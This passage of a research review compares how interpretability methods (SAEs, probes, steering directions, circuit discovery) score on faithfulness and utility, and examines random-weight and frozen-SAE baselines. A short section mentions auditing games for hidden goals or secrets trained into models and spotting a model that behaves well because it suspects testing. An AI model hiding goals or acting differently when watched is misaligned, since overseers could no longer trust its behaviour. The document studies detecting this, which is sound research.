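In one case, a script given to Gemma-3-27B contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the investigating agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names evidently caused the error.

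Karvonen and colleagues turned each such experiment into a claim that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can call one of three tools up to five times. The tools are an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in prose; and an SAE with a written description of each latent. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

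| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of calls or tokens per call made no real difference, and neither did a night of automated prompt improvement.

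The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions did not mention the difference between models that can and cannot generate text, and Opus correctly predicted that the reminder would have no effect. In another case, Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

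These successes and failures roughly cancelled out. With the autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect, and its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. The tools' output almost always included descriptions of both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the causal link appeared in the autoencoder's output for only three. A description can therefore fit the activations well without showing which part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

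This result does not conflict with Pando's, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, not gradient methods. They also excluded steering and activation patching, since a predictor that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment. Anyone with access to the model could run that experiment, so the task is only a stand-in for cases where no such check is possible, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

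The study also tests the discovery argument on four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of some odd behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Such tools may still be useful for discovery, since noticing a strange behaviour among thousands of conversations is a different problem from explaining one already described.

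### Trained-in behaviour and natural behaviour

The same kinds of tool have helped in auditing games, in which an investigator looks for a secret or a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces. For example, to find the secret word of a model trained to hide it, an investigator can look at which concepts are active just before the reply and pick out any that the conversation hasn't mentioned. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so nothing looks out of place.

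Pando's models are also fine-tuned, yet SAEs did not help there either. This is probably because all ten fields appear in every prompt, so the ones that decide the output don't stand out. Whether a tool helps may therefore depend less on how the model acquired a behaviour than on whether the behaviour leaves something in the activations that the prompt does not explain.

The choice of test case limits both studies. Pando's rules are simple, its fields are explicit, and its models have only two billion parameters. Zhong and colleagues consider this a favourable setting, so they expect tools that fail in it to do no better in a real audit. That seems reasonable for tools meant to show which inputs matter, but less so for tools meant to reveal a concept that is missing from the prompt. CHIVE's behaviours are more natural, but its pipeline keeps only those whose cause can be isolated with a clean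 edit, which excludes behaviours with many weak causes. Neither study shows whether any tool would help explain such behaviours.

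## How often the two kinds of score rank methods the same way

Most benchmarks so far score either faithfulness or utility, so readers have to compare the rankings themselves. A few studies score the same SAEs, directions or circuits in two ways and check whether the rankings match. The rankings match more often than chance, but not often enough for one score to replace the other. None of these studies compares a causal measure of faithfulness with a practical task.

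### Ninety SAEs scored twice

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and gave each one an autointerpretability score from SAEBench and a steering score from AxBench. The SAEs cover three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six sparsity levels, with about 16,000 latents each. For each SAE, they drew 100 latents at random from 1,000 that already had descriptions. They averaged the description scores of those 100, then steered the model with each latent while a judge looked for the described concept in the output.

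Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, every pair of SAEs is either concordant or discordant, so the share ordered alike is

$$\frac{C}{C + D} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2} = \frac{1.298}{2} \approx 0.65$$

Given two of these SAEs, the one with the better descriptions therefore steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The interval corresponds to 58 to 71 percent. Across AxBench's nine methods, the tau between detection and steering was similarly low, at 0.22.

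Part of this modest agreement may come from the descriptions, because both scores depend on them. If a latent for horses is wrongly described as "racing", both scores fall, whatever the latent does in the model. Some descriptions are also too vague to steer toward, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts".

Random errors in either score, by contrast, weaken the correlation. The average steering score was only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so small errors can change an SAE's rank. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that autointerpretability scores also depend on which models write and judge the descriptions. Wang and colleagues used the same pipeline for all their SAEs, but another pipeline might have ranked them differently. The true agreement could therefore be higher or lower than 0.298.

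The autointerpretability score doesn't measure causal faithfulness, so the study shows how useful readable latents are for steering but gives only indirect evidence about whether faithful latents are useful for it.

### Closer agreement among sparse SAEs

Agreement varies a lot between groups of SAEs. The last column gives the range that would contain tau 95 percent of the time if the scores were shuffled at random.

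| Group | SAEs | Tau | Pairs ordered alike | Tau with shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 about 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 77% | −0.37 to 0.37 |
| L0 about 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 68% | −0.37 to 0.37 |
| L0 about 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% | −0.39 to 0.37 |
| L0 about 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% | −0.37 to 0.37 |
| L0 about 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 39% | −0.39 to 0.37 |
| L0 about 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 48% | −0.39 to 0.37 |
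| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 71% | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 69% | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 68% | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 66% | −0.35 to 0.35 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 40% | −0.35 to 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 73% | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 65% | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | 61% | −0.26 to 0.26 |

Only six of the 14 values fall outside the range for shuffled scores, and none of those six is negative. The data therefore don't show that readable latents steer worse in Gated or dense SAEs, though there are too few values to rule it out.

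The two kinds of score agree clearly better than the overall figure implies when L0 is between 50 and 150, the sparsity range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend. SAEs with unusually many active latents per token, such as 820, pull the average down. The autointerpretability score could therefore be of some use to someone choosing among sparse SAEs.

Wang and colleagues present these groups as comparisons that vary one factor at a time, but each sparsity group and each design group mixes SAEs from all three models. Differences between the models could therefore raise or lower the tau values for those groups. The single-model groups don't have this problem, and their average tau is 0.33.

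### Choosing latents by their effect on confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the agreement was weak because many latents can't steer at all, as Arad and colleagues had found. They therefore designed a rule for picking out the latents that can. The model reads "From my experience," once normally and once with a single latent amplified tenfold. If $p$ is the probability of the most likely next token in each run, the change in token confidence is

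$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\text{amplified}} + \ln p_{\text{normal}}$$

If amplification raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9, $\Delta C$ is about −1.5. If it lowers the probability to 0.02, $\Delta C$ is about 2.3. The rule favours latents at both extremes, because a value near zero suggests that the latent has little effect on the next token. Unlike Arad and colleagues' output score, the rule does not account for which words become more likely, so a latent that makes the model repeat one meaningless word would rank very high.

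The rule still improved steering more than the output score did:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52 percent over the output score, but the averages in the table imply an improvement of about 30 percent. The larger figure may be an average of the percentages for individual SAEs, which can be very large when the starting score is low.

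Some of the improvement may also come from how they chose the number of latents. They formed several sets for each SAE, some with as few as one to five latents from each extreme, measured how well each set steered, and kept the best. This would raise the score even if the rule were worthless. For example, if one latent in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1, but someone who draws ten latents at random and keeps the best one gets a score of 1 about 65 percent of the time. The real effect should be smaller because the sets overlap. The comparison with the output score is fairer because both rules selected the same number of latents, but that number was the one that worked best for the new rule.

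### Whether the agreement vanishes after selection

Wang and colleagues then repeated the correlation and got a tau of −0.069, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. They conclude that interpretability and utility are unrelated, or even opposed, among the latents that steer best. The calculation doesn't support this, because it replaces the steering score with the percentage gain over the same SAE's score before selection. An SAE that already steered well therefore gets a smaller percentage gain for the same improvement.

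Three invented SAEs show how much this matters:

| SAE | Autointerpretability | Steering before selection | Steering after selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |
| B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 75% |

More interpretable SAEs steer better both before and after selection (tau = 1 in both cases), but selection improves their steering less (tau = −1).

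The published numbers may even point the other way. With $s$ as the steering score and $g$ as the gain,

$$\ln s_{\text{after}} = \ln s_{\text{before}} + \ln(1 + g)$$

The first term on the right rises with interpretability, which was the original finding. If the gain is unrelated to interpretability, the second term doesn't change this relationship, so the score after selection should still rise with interpretability. This reasoning is exact for covariances but only approximate for rank correlations. Wang and colleagues don't report the tau between interpretability and the steering score after selection, which would test this directly.

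A second mismatch is that the interpretability score in this calculation is still the average for all 100 latents, including those that the rule discarded. The result therefore can't show whether the latents that steer best are hard to describe. It shows only that SAEs with better descriptions don't gain proportionally more from selection.

### The best direction for each task

Comparing whole SAEs mixes many latents together. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead compared single directions for the same concept, using instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their directions form a continuous series:

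$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction avoids variation unrelated to the concept, which suits a probe, and as $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the ordinary difference-in-means.

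The two-number activation that illustrated AxBench's results shows what happens in between. Its first number is the concept signal plus $10n$ and its second is $n$, where $n$ is an unrelated quantity. If $n$ has variance 1, the formula gives a direction proportional to $(1 + \lambda, -10)$. At $\lambda = 0$ this is $(1, -10)$, the perfect probe. At $\lambda = 99$ it is $(10, -1)$, and the direction approaches $(1, 0)$ as $\lambda$ grows.

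A direction might seem to steer better only because the experimenter applied it more strongly. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. They also varied the layer, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference-in-means as those that probed best.

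The best direction for steering was less predictable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the difference-in-means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matching texts. The best direction for detection therefore differs from the best one for steering, which isn't always the difference-in-means.

Other studies also find that good detection and good steering do not always occur together. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering vectors for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far they separated positive from negative examples and how well they steered. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept where a direction detects the concept well but steers the model away from it. Reversing such directions improved steering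 by up to 138 percent. In image models, *SwordBench* (2026) found that one method steered perfectly on one dataset but did not separate the classes well.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a predictor of steering other than detection. Across 24 groups of concepts, steering had stronger effects for concepts whose directions line up with the ones the model uses to choose its next word. Like Arad and colleagues' output score, this measure is based on what a direction does to the output.

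### An early attempt to score accuracy and control together

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tried to use the same intervention to judge whether an explanation is correct and whether it is useful. They compared SAEs, linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation to the logit lens. They put all four methods into a common form, in which the method turns an activation into features, the experimenter edits one feature, and the method turns the result back into an activation. The logit lens has no built-in way to do the last step, so they used an approximate inverse of the matrix that converts activations into word scores.

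The tests used ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that mention the topic after the experimenter increases the topic's feature. A second measure tracks how coherent the text remains as the success rate rises. A language model rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

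The two lenses did best, except on Gemma-2-2B, where ReFT-r1 was competitive. With the lenses, roughly half of outputs or slightly more mentioned the topic while the text stayed close to its normal coherence. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activations to succeed. The probes are another case of mediocre control despite perfect detection, since they had classified every training and test example correctly. Prompting combined success and coherence better than any of these methods.

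Wrong labels seem to explain some of the SAEs' failures. For example, one latent labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans instead. The choice of topics also favours the lenses, because the test checks for a particular word or phrase and every feature in the logit lens is a token. On three broader concepts (religion, gendered language and French), no interpretability method did well consistently, and the logit lens couldn't represent French at all.

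Bhalla and colleagues use the success rate to measure whether an explanation is correct, but it is also the main component of their usefulness measure, so the two measures can hardly rank methods differently. A successful edit also doesn't show that the model normally uses the edited direction. SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to lens edits even when both succeeded, so at least two quite different changes can produce the same word.

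### When a more faithful circuit behaves worse

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits with better faithfulness scores also behave better on new prompts. Their faithfulness score is the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the circuit alone, measured on 100 validation prompts. A higher score means the probabilities are closer.

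Their behavioural measure, $Q$, is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. On a task about comparing years, $Q$ counts valid answers instead. To calculate $Q$, they always replace everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. $Q$ is therefore a second, simpler test of whether the circuit reproduces the model, not a practical task.

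Two circuits of equal size count as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the lower $Q$. Some misranking is unavoidable, because the scores measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.90 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The second circuit is much closer to the model, with a divergence of 0.007 compared with 0.41, but only the first gives the same answer as the model.

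Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks. The methods were EAP and EAP-IG, the attribution methods that did well in MIB; ACDC, which removes edges one by one; and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. Four of the tasks, including IOI in GPT-2 small, use pretrained language models. The other ten use InterpBench's small transformers with built-in circuits. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among circuits from the same method, and the average loss of $Q$ in those pairs, in percentage points.

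| Replacement in the faithfulness test | Pretrained: misranked | Pretrained: loss | InterpBench: misranked | InterpBench: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 18.0% | 1.39 | 8.7% | 0.20 |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 2.28 | 12.0% | 0.74 |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 5.55 | 28.9% | 2.27 |

Geng and colleagues include tied pairs in the total but don't count them as misranked, so a misranking rate of 18 percent means that tau is at most $1 - 2 \times 0.18 = 0.64$. With zeros, tau is at most 0.18. InterpBench's lower misranking rates may partly reflect ties, since several methods found circuits there that matched the model on every answer.

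Most of the misrankings in the first row were small. In the pretrained models, half of them meant a loss of 0.67 points or less. Geng and colleagues test each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Another sample of prompts could easily reverse a difference that small. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate in the pretrained models, at 24.4 percent, but its average loss was only 1.1 points because many of its circuits were almost equally good.

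The score fails more badly when it replaces activations with zeros. Geng and colleagues also tested the score without any discovery method, by swapping some components of known circuits for others. On the year-comparison task, the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits rose from 4.4 percent with activations from other prompts to 53.4 percent with zeros, slightly worse than guessing. In one InterpBench model, the score with zeros ranked the edited circuit above the built-in one 72 percent of the time, even though those edited circuits matched the model on 61 percentage points fewer answers. This comparison somewhat favours activations from other prompts, because $Q$ uses them too. But the built-in circuit is known to be right, so ranking a much worse one above it is still a failure.

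The proposed cause is that ablating the rest of the network changes the inputs to the circuit. A circuit may score well because it still works on those unusual inputs, while a better one may score poorly because it depends on a signal that the ablation removed. Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes a success easier to find, but each correction had to work on the second set of prompts too.

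MIB replaces activations with values from counterfactual inputs, which is closest to the first row of the table, so its scores should avoid the worst of this problem. It uses the difference between logits instead of the KL divergence. A similar measure misranked 16.4 percent of pairs in the pretrained models, so changing the formula makes little difference in those models. These results concern small differences between circuits of one size, whereas Mueller and colleagues average over many sizes and mostly compare methods with larger gaps.

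### How families of methods place across the suites

The suites test different methods, so comparing the suites requires grouping related methods. The table uses the original results from each suite. The AxBench positions are ranks among the nine methods that have both scores.

| Family | RAVEL | MIB | AxBench: detection | AxBench: steering | Probing and prediction tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
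| Directions trained by intervening on the model | First (DAS) | First for variables (DAS) | Third (ReFT-r1), sixth (SSV) | Second (ReFT-r1), ninth (SSV) | – |
| Masks over neurons | Second | Usually second for variables | – | – | – |
| Linear probes | Third (adversarial probe) | – | Second | Eighth | As good as SAE probes or better |
| Difference-in-means | – | – | First | Third | – |
| SAEs | Close behind the adversarial probe | No better than neurons | Eighth by label, fifth by AUROC | Fourth by label, fifth by AUROC | No gain over ordinary methods |
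| PCA | Last | Close to SAEs or above them | Ninth | Seventh | One of the ordinary baselines |
| Prompting | – | – | Fourth | First | Best for hidden rules when the model explains itself truthfully |
| Gradient attribution | – | Among the best for circuits | Worse than guessing | – | The only tools that helped find hidden rules |

Faithfulness and utility rankings of interpretability methods agree at a coarse level. The best supervised methods lead both rankings, while SAEs and PCA trail in both. DAS, which is supervised, comes first in RAVEL and MIB, and the leading learned directions in AxBench also use labelled examples.

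The agreement is weaker for supervised methods in general. The supervised methods in AxBench (difference-in-means, the linear probe, ReFT-r1 and SSV) fit their directions to examples of the concept, while the unsupervised ones (PCA, LAT and the SAE) find structure in the activations. In all 12 pairings of a supervised method with an unsupervised one, the supervised method detects the concept better, but it steers better only in the six that include ReFT-r1 or difference-in-means. The linear probe and SSV steer worse than all three unsupervised methods.

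A method usually does best on the task that most resembles its training, as DAS and the probes do. SSV is an exception because it was trained to steer but came last at steering, though Heyman and Vandeputte's results with a similar vector suggest that its training caused the poor result. Gradient methods helped to find circuits and hidden rules, tasks that involve identifying which input or component affects a decision, but failed in AxBench when used to mark where a concept appears.

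The agreement between families may also arise from the choice of test concepts, which has little to do with faithfulness. Like RAVEL, every suite in the table tests concepts that researchers chose beforehand, so methods trained on those concepts have an advantage on both kinds of score. As unsupervised methods such as Shafran and colleagues' regions improve, the two rankings could become more or less alike.

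### The missing comparison

No published study appears to correlate RAVEL or MIB scores with performance on a practical task for the same methods. DAS has no AxBench score, and Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 has no score in the original RAVEL or MIB. Only PCA, SAEs and a linear probe appear in both RAVEL and AxBench. RAVEL ranks the probe first, the SAE second and PCA third. AxBench's detection scores give the same order, but its steering scores order only one of the three pairs the same way as RAVEL. Two random orders of three methods match one time in six, and the two benchmarks use different models and train their probes differently, so this comparison is very weak evidence of how often the two kinds of score agree.

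The data for a better test may already exist. Wang and colleagues also ran SAEBench's version of RAVEL on their 90 SAEs, but they correlated only the autointerpretability score with steering. Correlating the RAVEL scores with steering would show whether SAEs that separate attributes better also steer better. This test would still compare only SAEs, and no single score can fully represent SAEBench, because its measures can conflict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.66 between completeness and having one meaning per latent.

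The closest precedent comes from research on editing facts in language models. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the model's normal activations at one layer, and measures how far the right answer recovers. A large recovery suggests that the layer matters for the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing results also predict how well edits at a layer work, by predicting edit success first from the layer alone and then from the layer and the tracing result together. Across several kinds of edit and editing method, adding the tracing result explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation in success, so it was almost no help in choosing where to edit. The study ranks layers instead of interpretability methods, but it compares a causal measurement with performance on a practical task.

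## Random baselines that score almost as well as trained methods

Comparing two rankings is informative only if both scores measure something the methods learned about the model. A null control checks this by running the same procedure on something that can't contain the answer. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found that activity in parts of its brain predicted the emotional content, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI, such as a probe that could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights.

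Experimenters can create a random control for an interpretability method by randomising either the model or part of the method. If the control scores as well as the trained method, the score doesn't show that the method learned anything about the model, though it may have learned something the score doesn't measure. Twenty random controls are enough for a simple significance test, because a method that is no better than the controls would rank first among the 21 only about 5 percent of the time.

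### SAEs trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a further control, they used the trained model but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so a repeated token had a different embedding each time.

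A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and a judge used the descriptions to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. The noise control scored near chance. In the largest model, the scores for random weights overlapped with those for trained weights. The gap between random and trained weights was wider in small models. An earlier study of models that play chess also found much better latents in trained models than in random ones.

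One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words are rare. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer of random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active, only with different directions, so an SAE can find them even though the model has learned nothing.

The scores did not reflect one difference between the latents. In random models, latents tended to activate on one or a few distinct tokens, while in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest kind to describe. They also recalled that Anthropic had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023 and could make little sense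 of any latents except the single-token ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores fail to show SAEs finding more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

### Freezing half of the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the real model and randomised part of the SAE. Their frozen decoder gives each latent a fixed random direction, while the encoder trains as usual. Their frozen encoder sets at random which activations each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder. Their soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions but lets each one move, as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

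The main experiments use BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs have 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, with an L0 of 80, 115, 160, 225 or 320. Each was trained on 500 million tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues report that random baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 on autointerpretability, 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing (SAEBench's version of RAVEL), compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table reports scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

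| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The strictly frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing, but only the soft-frozen decoder comes close on causal editing. The strictly frozen decoder's gap in editing is larger than it looks, assuming an intervention with no effect would score about 0.5. It then keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing. On probing, where guessing scores 0.5, it keeps 87 percent of the advantage over guessing.

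This difference makes sense because sparse probing uses only the latents' activation strengths, which come from the encoder, and the frozen decoder's encoder is fully trained. The frozen encoder is therefore the better control for probing, and it keeps only 62 percent of the advantage over guessing. The same applies to autointerpretability, where the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 but only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). Even the frozen decoder in the table isn't fully random, since its directions are drawn from a distribution that matches the spread of real activations.

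The causal editing results at the other two layers are not very informative because trained SAEs have almost no advantage there, scoring only 0.51 to 0.53 against 0.48 to 0.52 for the baselines. On probing, the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline ranges from 0.2 points for JumpReLU at layer 12 to 7.7 points for JumpReLU at layer 19.

In 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a baseline, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. One win was against a baseline that had evidently failed to train, since it explained none of the variance. But with three runs per version, significance tests could easily miss a real difference, and quoting the best baseline for each score favours the baselines.

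### What a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to these results, but an obvious objection is that the soft-frozen decoder isn't very frozen. If $s$ is a latent's starting direction, the rule allows the latent to move to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $s$, and all three vectors have length one. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore choose $u$ to point almost exactly at the feature and raise the similarity to about 0.6. Adding 10 units along this latent moves the activation about 6 units along the feature. The rest of the change goes in a random direction, which the model may largely ignore.

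Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a decoder is very unlikely to represent true features. With $n$ as the number of dimensions, $m$ as the number of latents and $\tau$ as the minimum similarity, the probability that any latent can reach a given feature is at most

$$m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-737} < 10^{-315}$$

This rules out exact alignment but not a similarity of 0.6, which might be enough for editing.

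They also tried stricter limits. The second column below gives $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, the highest similarity a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. All the SAEs start from uniformly random directions, so the fully frozen one differs slightly from the one in the previous table.

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
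|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues find that the causal editing score barely falls as the limit tightens to 0.95, and conclude that the score is a poor test of whether the SAE has learned the right directions. But going from 0.95 to fixing the directions completely lowers the score by 0.12, more than twice the drop from tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95. This suggests that the editing score does depend on learned directions, and that a small learned component is enough for a good score. The two conclusions are compatible because RAVEL can detect whether a decoder has learned something, but not whether its directions are close to the model's features.

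### Useful directions in a large random dictionary

Another objection is that a dictionary with tens of thousands of random directions may contain some useful ones, although it almost certainly contains no close match for a particular feature. Among $m = 73{,}728$ random directions in $n = 2{,}304$ dimensions, the best match for a given feature has a similarity of only about $\sqrt{2\ln m/n} \approx 0.1$. But a trained encoder can choose a different combination of random directions for each activation, which improves reconstruction a lot. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the frozen-decoder test to embeddings of satellite data. With 16 directions chosen from 1,024 random ones, the baseline explained 78 percent of the variance in one dataset, compared with 70 percent for the first 16 principal components. Trained SAEs still reconstructed the embeddings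 better at every sparsity. In a second dataset, they left 8 percent of the variance unexplained, while the baseline left almost half.

Another possible defense of SAEs is that groups of latents, rather than single latents, represent concepts. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label single latents and steer with them, and that the baselines stay close to trained SAEs even when a probe uses five latents. The second reply is weaker, because on Gemma's layer 12 the gap between the trained BatchTopK SAE and the best baseline grew from 2.9 points with one latent to 5.2 with five.

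### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the right number of latents and L0, and compared each true feature with its closest latent.

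When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK had latents with similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the problem was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all from among the most common.

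This is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the features behind them. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to language models, because 3,200 directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than 73,728 do in 2,304. TopK's advantage doesn't seem to carry over either, since on Gemma its frozen versions were about as close to the trained SAE as those of the other designs. However, TopK also came first on *SynthSAEBench*, a larger artificial test.

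*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a result more favourable to trained methods on small problems. With 100 true features, the directions from a trained TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.87 to the true ones, compared with 0.30 for random directions. The trained directions were therefore a much better starting point for another algorithm that searches for the features. With 5,000 or more features, this advantage disappeared, and neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

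The first version of the frozen-baseline paper concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version, listed at ICML 2026, concludes only that current metrics are not enough to show that they do. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because trained SAEs beat the strictly frozen baselines on most scores.

### Comparing scores above a random baseline

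A near-tie with a random baseline matters more for faithfulness than for utility. A latent that detects nurses in biographies is useful whether or not its direction was learned, so the tie shows only that training the decoder added little. But a claim that the latents are the model's own features loses most of its support if random directions score as well. Utility scores also need controls when they are used as evidence of what a method learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a utility benchmark without a null can produce the same kind of false positive.

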